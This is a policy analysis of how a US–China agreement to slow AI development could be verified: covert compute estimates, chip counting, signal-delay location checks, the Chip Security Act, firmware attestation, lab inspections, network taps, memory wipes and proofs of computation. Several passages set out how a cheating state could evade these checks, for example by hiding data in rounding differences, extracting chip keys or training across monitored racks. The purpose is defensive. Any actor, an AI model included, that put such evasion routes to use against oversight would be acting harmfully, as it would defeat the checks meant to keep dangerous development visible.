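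Defenders can also argue that headline rates of algorithmic progress overstate what a small project gains, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a new model design might make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. If most progress is like this, the dates in the later rows of the table are too early, because methods that shrink a run from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP may do much less to shrink one from 10²⁴ to 10²³. Davidson thinks the effect does little to slow the leading companies, which work at large scale, but it matters more for someone trying to stay below a limit.

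Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so if an agreement stops the most advanced developers, there is no newer model to copy. This limit does not help if the dangerous model already exists, and it holds only if the developer can keep people from collecting the model's answers in bulk.

Another defence is for responsible developers to stay ahead, accepting that old capabilities will spread. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, the researcher Heim pointed out that the compute used for AI had been doubling every six months, faster than the compute needed for a given ability was falling. Large companies and governments should therefore have better models than a criminal with a home computer, and could use them for defence. This is a reasonable hope for hacking, but it is much less comforting for biology, because a better model does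 not by itself stop an infection.

### What a small hidden share could do

Some compute will probably stay outside any agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before a deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for later detection. A reader quotes these figures in a comment on *additional research for plan a*, the group's list of open questions. The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects.

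Even these small shares amount to a lot of compute. In its scenario of Chinese cheating, the AI Futures Project assumes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed used in the table above, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks, if the operator could connect them all. Such a project could easily exceed every training limit discussed so far.

The group nevertheless expects the project to take more than a decade to become decisive, because new capabilities require much research as well as one large run. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half doing AI research. That is 200 times as much as the hidden project has. When a reader asked why the project should need ten years for work that the open race would finish in about one, the group replied that compute is a key driver of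 progress.

A calculation shows how much this answer depends on algorithms. Suppose 100 million H100-equivalents would need one year to finish the remaining research. If methods never improved, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 200 years. If each chip's work becomes *g* times as productive every year, they finish after *T* years, where (*g*ᵀ − 1) / ln *g* = 200. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the 200 in this equation becomes about 67.

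| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time with 500,000 H100-equivalents | Time with 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 2-fold | 7.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |

This calculation is much cruder than the group's own model. It treats compute as the only input, ignores the chance that spies find the project, and assumes the project gets each year's improvements automatically. At these rates, tripling the number of hidden chips shortens the time needed by between half a year and about three years, whereas slowing the yearly algorithmic gain from threefold to 1.5-fold adds four to six years. A deal meant to last more than a decade therefore has to slow algorithmic progress, or at least keep it from reaching the hidden project.

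GPU wear could also help the verifier. One critic of the plan believed that most GPUs fail after about five years of use. If that is right and the project cannot replace its GPUs, it might never finish if progress is slow, though fast progress would let it finish in time.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping research on new capabilities at 15% of AI companies' compute from January 2027. Their example company starts at 64%, and they roughly estimate that this fourfold cut would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by only one year. Their estimate is compatible with the covert-project forecast, because a hidden project would face a far deeper cut in compute.

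### Why an agreement might last only a decade or two

The AI Futures Project builds its recommended agreement, Plan A, around these constraints. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) why the agreement needs to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

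One reason is that political agreements may not last. The START treaties lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander's next reason is hidden compute, which he puts at 1.5% of the total. The group thinks that amount would take somewhat more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. Once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, rivals can no longer trust each other's promises, because either could hide a few such machines. Preventing that indefinitely might require very intrusive policing or slower economic growth, so Alexander would rather use the time to make AI safe.

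Plan A tries to lengthen this period by letting compute grow while holding back algorithms. The group prefers this because a cheat can copy ideas but not chips. The plan would also make AI research public, partly to weaken companies' incentive to pay for discoveries that their rivals could use at once. However, publication would also make each discovery available to any hidden project. According to a comment below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the plan's authors has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than openness.

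Some critics doubt that regulators could slow algorithmic progress much. One expected them to slow it by no more than a factor of two, because officials would struggle to tell a harmless improvement from a dangerous one. If algorithms would otherwise improve threefold a year, halving that pace gives about 1.7-fold a year. In the calculation above, that extends the smaller hidden project from 4.9 years to 8.6, a useful delay but still less than a decade. The critic preferred to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Another participant thought that heavy limits on the supply of compute might gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms continued to improve. Fewer chips would also leave less computing power for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed.

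Other critics expect the period to end much sooner. One argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on giant data centres would achieve little. The human brain is the main evidence that such an algorithm could exist. A reader of the group's research list put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of one H100. Twenty-five years at that rate is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and this total leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain.

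The critic proposes restricting publication and limiting advanced research to vetted people. This would slow the spread of a breakthrough, but it would not protect an agreement between two governments that both knew the algorithm. As another commenter noted, each could run it secretly on hardware the other could not find. Kokotajlo, who defended the plan in the discussion, also worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

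The critics are right that a steady yearly rate leaves out a sudden breakthrough, but the brain's example doesn't show when one might happen. A planner can assume a fixed chance of a breakthrough each year. If that chance is 3%, limits on large training runs have a 74% chance of lasting ten years without one and a 54% chance of lasting twenty. At 10%, those chances fall to 35% and 12%.

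## Measures that could start within months

Limits on large training runs weaken every year as developers learn to do more with less compute, so a crude check that starts in 2027 may be worth more than a precise one that starts in 2031. Governments could begin crude checks without new hardware by counting chips, estimating their locations, updating their built-in software and sending inspectors into AI companies. For most of these measures, laws and agreements will take longer than the engineering.

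### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers may learn to train one model across many small sites that are hard to spot. The verifier would add up what the factories produced, use the sales records of designers such as Nvidia and Huawei to trace chips to their buyers, and have inspectors count the chips at each declared site. Chips that appear in the records but not at any site are broken, lost or hidden. After the first count, cameras or repeat visits would check that the chips had not moved.

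Scher and Thiergart say inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access. A government can also demand records from its own companies within weeks, though tracing years of resales would take longer. Resales are the method's main weakness. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case in which more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

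Investigators can learn a lot from records even without the other side's help. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers to identify three likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips into China. The routes involved purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and an importer that had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips.

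According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that a cooperative count by the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in giant data centres and the rest through customer records. The remaining 1.5% is a cautious planning figure, because it is slightly above the top of the group's range for what China could divert, which is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute. Even so, 1.5% of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the group's scenario for early 2029 would be 3 million.

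Smuggling figures give a rough check on these estimates. Smugglers reportedly took 450,000 or more chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip counts as one H100, that is about 30% of the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a hidden stock, 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the same rate, the total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of 2028. This makes the group's median plausible in size, but the two figures measure different things. Smuggled chips are missing from American records, yet many may be in ordinary Chinese companies and universities, where the Chinese government could find and declare them. A hidden stock could also include chips made in China, which smuggling figures exclude. Counting those chips would depend on Chinese factories' records, so foreign auditors would need to watch production there.

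The smuggling figure is also very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, but researchers have to estimate how many went undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and ten times if 90% does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. But in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

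### Looking for hidden sites from outside

Satellites and electricity data can help find chips missing from the records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how satellite images can show specialised cooling equipment, while infrared images show the heat that chips give off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. This kind of monitoring doesn't require an agreement, and IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally.

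Power use is a good clue for finding large sites. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a hidden site with 500,000 of them would draw 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station might produce. If the operator spread the same chips over 100 sites, each would draw only 7 megawatts and could pass for a factory. A cluster of sixteen chips would draw about 22 kilowatts, which satellites are unlikely to detect.

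A government can also disguise a large site. Wasil and colleagues suggest it might build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant so that its power consumption is harder to see. Outside monitoring therefore works best for choosing where to inspect. A hot building with an unexplained power line is a good reason to ask for a visit, but it doesn't prove that anyone is training a model there.

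### Locating a chip by signal delay

To locate a chip, a trusted computer called a landmark server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. If it takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

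An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. If an exporter says a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of it. If a smuggler had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

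Tests of the general method are encouraging. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports that a system using internet delays could locate devices to within 100 kilometres across much of the area tested. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fool. Officials could use it to determine roughly which country a chip is in. Tim Fist of IFP told Reuters that this is far more than US export officials currently know (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

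The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by CSET, the Georgetown research centre that held the 2025 workshop on automated AI research. *Tracking AI Chips* compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections in which the owner mails in the chip, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and signal delay. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria.

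In simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. This strongly supports using delay checks first, though a simulation can't show how real smugglers would respond. CSET still wants physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

CSET also warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. The checks produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but nobody knows how much smuggling they would deter. Chips may change hands several times, so CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be. It also wants an independent company certified by the US government to run the servers, because a chip seller would have a conflict of interest.

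A smuggler could disconnect the chip. Investigators could treat a chip that stops replying as a lead, but chips also stop replying when they break or their owners switch them off. If 2% of a million exported chips stopped replying for innocent reasons each year, investigators would have 20,000 false leads. That could overwhelm the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

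A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore cannot replace checks on use. Catching chips that have moved to the wrong country is still useful in itself, so the article goes too far in concluding that location tracking creates more problems than it solves.

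Verifying a treaty would need more precise location checks than enforcing export controls does. A check accurate to 100 kilometres can show that a chip has left Singapore, but it cannot distinguish a declared data centre in Beijing from a secret one across the city. The verifier would have to put landmark servers inside the declared buildings or send people to count the chips. Location checks can therefore start quickly as an aid to a treaty's chip count, but they cannot replace it.

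### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling. A House of Representatives committee voted 42–0 to advance it (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which includes language from the Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026), but the measure was not yet law on 9 December.

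Congress had been working on the chip measures for months. Criticism of Nvidia at Huang's Senate hearing then helped win support for them, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the package for the first time on the day of the hearing (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

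The table uses the deadlines in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version that Huizenga (2026) offered for the defence bill in June. Negotiators may have changed the deadlines since. The dates assume that the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026.

| What the Commerce Department would do | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | Late July 2027 |
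| Propose rules | 270 days after enactment | Late September 2027 |
| Issue final rules and require a mechanism on exported chips | One year after enactment | End of 2027 |
| Assess possible improvements | Two years after enactment, then yearly for three years | End of 2028 for the first |
| Require improvements, if it chooses to | Two years after an assessment | End of 2030 for the first |

The first requirement could therefore arrive around the end of 2027. On the middle forecast given earlier, there is a 25% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by then. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first requirement, and that the deadlines are upper limits, so the Commerce Department could act sooner. Since Nvidia already has location software, pressing the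 department to do so may be one of the easiest ways to save time.

The chip industry questions whether the requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, though he had nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Its own software makes the claim of infeasibility hard to accept for its newest chips.

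Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, instead of signal delay. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so someone cheating might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The text also rules out any requirement for kill switches or for location checks that need physical changes to chips. These limits make a quick start easier but postpone stronger protection.

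The bill would be only a partial foundation for a treaty. Its requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, and China would surely want to count those. The bill would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but would not require it to. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because treaty verifiers could use it later. This is a good suggestion, since a government that waits for a treaty to start keeping records will have to reconstruct years of sales.

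### Changing the firmware

Firmware is the basic software that starts a chip and controls how it works. Manufacturers can update it on chips they have already sold, so they can add some checks without opening a server. One is the delay check, in which the chip must sign a number and reply quickly.

Recent Nvidia chips already have much of what this requires. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the chip starts, it can compute a hash of its firmware, sign it and send it to a verifier, who checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved version. Confidential computing extends this check to the programs on the machine, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that it could also confirm that the model under test is the one in use. Attesting the firmware alone would not show whether the chip is training a model.

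New firmware could hash the weights that arrive at the chip and keep a list of the hashes to report. Training constantly changes the weights, so it would produce far more distinct hashes than running a few finished models. The operator might try to evade this check by disguising weights as other data, and engineers would need to find such tricks before governments relied on it.

Estimates of the lead time vary because they cover different amounts of work. Programmers might write a simple change in a few weeks, though one to two months is more realistic. The manufacturer then has to test it on each generation of chips, because a fault could halt expensive work or open a security hole. Operators also have to install it, and those with something to hide may refuse. Slashdot's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech* reports that Nvidia's location software would work first on its Blackwell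 chips, and that the company was studying options for two older generations.

Nvidia's schedule suggests that getting operators to adopt a tool can take longer than programming it. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but declined to say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. About a year later, it began requiring overseas cloud operators to run a verification tool. Planners should therefore allow one or two months for a simple update, but closer to a year for most operators to install it, unless governments make it compulsory. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also uses about a year as the standard for measures that governments could introduce soon.

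Firmware gives useful protection against smugglers and ordinary companies, but much less against a state, because a state that owns the chips can attack them in a laboratory for months. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the secret key. One computer in Singapore might then hold the keys of thousands of chips in Shenzhen and answer every location check for them with valid signatures and short delays.

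Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Until such methods mature, inspectors under a treaty should treat firmware reports as additional evidence and guard the servers against physical attack. Chips designed to resist such attacks would take years longer.

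### Inspectors inside laboratories

In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposed the boldest of the quick measures, *whole-lab inspection*, in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres and question staff, and would have read-only access to messages, work records, code and data on how the company uses its chips.

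AI companies already record much of the information inspectors would need, for their own purposes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are research into new capabilities. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and watch how much compute a company spends running models internally. They could also examine post-training data and measure how much a model improves. Trusted AI systems would help inspectors search the records.

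This would cover automated AI research, which sensors on chips can hardly distinguish from ordinary programming. An inspector who reads the request, the code and the team's messages is much more likely to know what a job is for. Inspectors can also start checking compliance with a new rule without waiting for anyone to build a device.

AI Frontiers claims that a slowdown therefore needs no new technology. This is largely right for declared work at companies that cooperate. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that access can often replace technical tools, although they say most of the verification methods they studied need years of research. Governments could probably place the first inspectors within a few months of an agreement, and start sooner with their own companies. But inspectors might not catch a state that was determined to cheat, because the company's own systems would supply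 most of the records and a government could help the company keep some work out of those records.

The risk that inspectors will leak company secrets is a serious objection to inspections. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of what inspectors would see, through hackers, bribed employees or compromised equipment. Even if that is true, stealing a few files is harder than reading the whole company's work every day. Inspectors who took new methods home could also speed up the cheating they were supposed to prevent, because the speed of a hidden project depends heavily on whether it gets the latest algorithms.

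Separate inspection rooms, limits on what inspectors may copy and secrecy rules would reduce this risk, but each restriction would also make it easier for a cheat to hide work. Privacy-preserving equipment is designed to avoid this trade-off, so it is worth continuing to develop even if inspections begin first. AI Frontiers itself expects the two countries to use the time gained by a slowdown to develop better verification.

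Both governments would also have to consent. AI Frontiers argues that they would have reason to, because mass unemployment, terrorism or an AI system out of control could harm both countries regardless of who built the system. It points to the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. This precedent shows that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at very sensitive sites. However, counting warheads did not require inspectors to read the designers' notes, and whole-lab inspection would require access closer to that. Wasil and colleagues note that a country's willingness to accept intrusive checks depends partly on how much it distrusts its rival and how seriously it takes the danger. A frightening accident could quickly change that willingness, but planners cannot rely on one happening.

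Finally, inspectors can only watch the laboratories they know about. To find hidden sites, AI Frontiers relies on auditing chip manufacturers, comparing production with declared compute, and checking satellite images and electricity use. Whole-lab inspection therefore depends on the same chip count as most other measures, and it also misses any chips left out of that count.

AI Frontiers suggests that if a country refused inspections or later withdrew from them, its rival could still slow its progress with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These actions might delay a dangerous project, but they would not show whether it had stopped, and they could provoke retaliation. A government deciding which checks to build should therefore not treat them as a substitute for access.

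## Equipment that could be added to existing data centres in one to two years

Inspectors inside an AI company would learn far more than they need to. Equipment around the chips could check narrower claims, such as whether a data centre runs only approved models, while revealing less about everything else. Engineers call this a *retrofit* because it works with existing chips and buildings. The most complete design is in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Cankaya designed it for the hardest case, in which the prover and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world.

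### From a request to a verdict

Suppose a customer asks a model in a declared data centre to translate a contract. The check would work like this:

1. The request enters through a cable with a network tap on it. The tap hashes all the traffic in agreed groups and sends the hashes to the verifier. It does not have to pick out individual requests, so its circuits can be very simple.
2. The translation leaves through the same cable, and the tap hashes that too. The prover stores the original data, along with a list of what each group of hashes represents. If it altered the data later, the hashes would no longer match.
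3. Days or months afterwards, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must then put the matching data into a sealed cluster inside its own building, together with the model and settings it says it used.
4. The cluster compares the data with the hashes, runs the declared model on the request again, and compares the new translation with the recorded one. It can also check whether the agreement allows that model and that use.
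5. If everything matches, the verifier learns only that the sample passed.

If the prover cannot produce the data, it fails the check. If the translation comes out differently, the result is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied about the model or a machine may have malfunctioned.

Neither state would trust a processor that the other had made. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's sealed cluster therefore contains at least three computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. No result leaves the cluster until the computers agree. A glass splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing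 else. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope.

A cheating prover might hide messages in details that nobody recomputes, such as the timing of the data or spare fields in the data's address labels. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would overwrite those fields with random numbers that the two parties generate together, and release the data on a fixed schedule. Engineers have built similar devices for ordinary networks, but as of April 2026 this one existed only as a design and a slow software simulation. The gateway works only if data can leave the building solely through the tapped cables, so guards and sensors would have to check for hidden radio links and signals in the power lines.

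### Why a small sample can be enough

If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes that checking a false record always exposes it.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
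| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |
| 5,000 | Almost certain | 99.3% |

The formula does not depend on the size of the data centre. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 5,000 of those requests, or one in 3.4 million, would almost certainly expose a prover who had falsified 0.1% of the total.

But 0.1% of 17 billion is 17 million false records a day. A prover who needed only 1,000 false records would have about a 0.03% chance of being caught each day, so sampling remains a poor check on rare requests.

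Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, because a single detection would expose it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain.

### Limits on communication

A simpler measure builds on the slow cables described earlier by limiting how much data can enter or leave each rack. During training, each update to a model with a trillion parameters (weights), at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte of data. A link that carries 400 gigabytes per second moves this in 2.5 seconds, while one limited to 10 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours, and training needs many thousands of updates.

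The limit could be even lower. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer estimates from Google's traffic that a rack serving text needs only about 20 kilobytes per second, and suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes per second. The same update would then take almost four months. A limit this low would rule out most work with video. Even a limit of 10 megabytes per second would require changes to some chatbots. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya calculates that 256 GPUs serving a chatbot can send 96 megabytes per second, because each fragment of a word travels in a wrapper of about 250 bytes. At that rate a 72-GPU rack would send 27 megabytes per second, so its operator would have to remove the wrappers to stay under 10.

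Developers can also reduce communication between racks by training each one separately for a while and then exchanging compressed summaries of what has changed. A rough calculation from one published run of this kind suggests that a limit of 10 megabytes per second might then slow the training of a trillion-parameter model about tenfold, rather than make it infeasible. Nobody knows whether the method works as well at that size. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run so far at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. This gap is somewhat reassuring today, but a limit on bandwidth would give developers a strong reason to improve these methods.

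The more serious weakness is the one noted earlier: a state could generate post-training attempts on monitored racks and update the weights at a hidden site. Clymer thinks that current equipment would hardly slow such a scheme, and that stopping it would take at least one of three stronger measures:

- recomputation so exact that a prover could slip hidden data into less than 0.01% of the output;
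- wiping the racks' memory every few minutes;
- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory.

When he wrote, he knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

### Can engineers repeat a computation exactly?

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An AI chip may change the order when it handles more requests at once, and the tiny difference can occasionally change which word the model produces. If the sealed cluster has to accept such differences, a cheating prover can encode a hidden message by choosing among the accepted answers.

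Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or word fragment, even when the verifier recomputes the output with good current methods. That is about 0.5% of the most a token can carry, or 50 times Clymer's threshold. Across a data centre with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that would be 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate assumes the worst case, in which the prover controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues expect the other remaining leaks to be far smaller. Faked hardware failures, for example, would carry about one kilobit a day.

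*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes to remove the uncertainty by having the prover record the type of chip, the exact weights and software, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. The cluster could then repeat every rounding step, emulating the chips in software if it lacked the same ones. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a small open model, though with an emulator he had not tried to make efficient.

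A critic in the discussion below the draft called exact repetition a much bigger demand than Cankaya implied. It requires every part of the system to behave identically, including mathematical libraries, communication software, custom code and the flow of data. Much of this software belongs to vendors who do not publish it, and any update can break the match. The critic expected that operators would have to either freeze their software or keep retesting it indefinitely, and that serious work, honest or not, would then move to unmonitored chips.

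Cankaya replied that exact repetition under fixed conditions is already normal for inference, and that anyone can test this by running the same request twice. The cluster mainly needs the order of the additions, which reveals very little about the model. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all earlier steps.

Cankaya has the better case on inference. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published code that gives identical results however many requests the chips process together, and reports little loss of speed. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports a loss of about 5%. Both reportedly use such methods in training too, so the critic may have overestimated how hard it is to make training repeatable. Checking one training step would still require the model's complete state just before it, which can be 10 or 20 terabytes. Cankaya advises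 verifying inference first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

### Wiping memory

A hidden training run has to keep its changing weights somewhere. If a verifier periodically erases everything in a rack and lets the operator reload only approved models, the run loses its progress.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how to wipe a machine's memory without trusting the operator. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the machine must calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. Each number depends on earlier ones, so calculating a late one requires calculating many others first. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is long enough to read a number from memory but too short to recalculate it. The machine has to hold all the numbers at once, because otherwise the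 operator could move hidden data from one part of memory to another during the wipe.

Amodo first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. Its engineers then measured calculation speeds on a server with H200 chips. Their simplest method would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes, because the security rule required calculating about 2,000 numbers for each one kept. Splitting the memory into sections greatly reduced the time. They scaled up their measurements to estimate a time of 43 minutes for one tray of a modern GB200 rack, not counting its disks. These figures are corrected because the first version of the analysis left out part of the security rule.

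Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte drive soon fell far below its advertised speed and took 95 minutes, which suggests that a system with 15 terabytes would take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might help, and so would keeping disks out of the racks.

Even without disks, a 43-minute wipe cannot be run every few minutes. Running it once a day would take up 3% of the chips' working time. Combined with a limit of 10 megabytes per second, a daily wipe would prevent a rack from receiving a full trillion-parameter update between wipes, but not a compressed update or a smaller model. Clymer also calculates that the wipe must reach more than 99.99% of a rack's memory to be sure of removing a hidden one-gigabyte model. Drivers, network equipment and the disks' control chips all hold some memory that is hard to erase.

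Clymer's third measure, accounting for the chips' work, avoids this downtime. The verifier reruns some declared jobs to find out how much computing or memory they need, then compares the total with what the racks can supply. If the declared jobs need nearly all of it, little is left for a hidden job. But inference often uses less than half of a chip's capacity for arithmetic, because moving data takes most of the time. Operators would have to use up the spare capacity with dummy calculations, or the verifier would have to count memory instead. Clymer thinks the memory-based version is probably workable.

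### Proofs without a sealed cluster

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A prover could give the verifier a hash of a secret model, then later use such a proof to show that this model produced a particular answer. The verifier would not need its own machine near the weights.

The usual objection to requiring proofs of computation is that they take too much computing. A self-described non-expert who tried this on very small models found that proving one token took over a million times as long as generating it. But he pointed out that the verifier could wait until the tokens had been generated to choose which ones to check. An operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove one token in a billion. It could then expect to be caught after falsifying about a billion tokens, which he estimated could carry a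 few gigabytes of data.

Later discussion changed both halves of this estimate. One of the people behind the AI Futures Project's Plan A had assumed that the operator would have to prove every token, and he accepted that random checks made the overhead much more tolerable. He then reported that, according to specialists he had spoken to, each proof would also have to cover all the preceding text, which might multiply the overhead by another 10,000. The experimenter answered that an operator could prove a single step by committing in advance to the intermediate results that the model stores as it processes text. But he realised that each false step could then hide about 30 kilobytes instead of one token, so a billion false steps could carry about 30 terabytes.

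He still thought this acceptable. It seems less so given that 30 terabytes would hold 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Proofs at this level would also need a bandwidth limit.

Better proof systems may need much less computation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one older GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The GPU could have processed the tokens in less than a second, so the proof took a few thousand times as long. At that speed, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of a day's proofs failed, a verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false.

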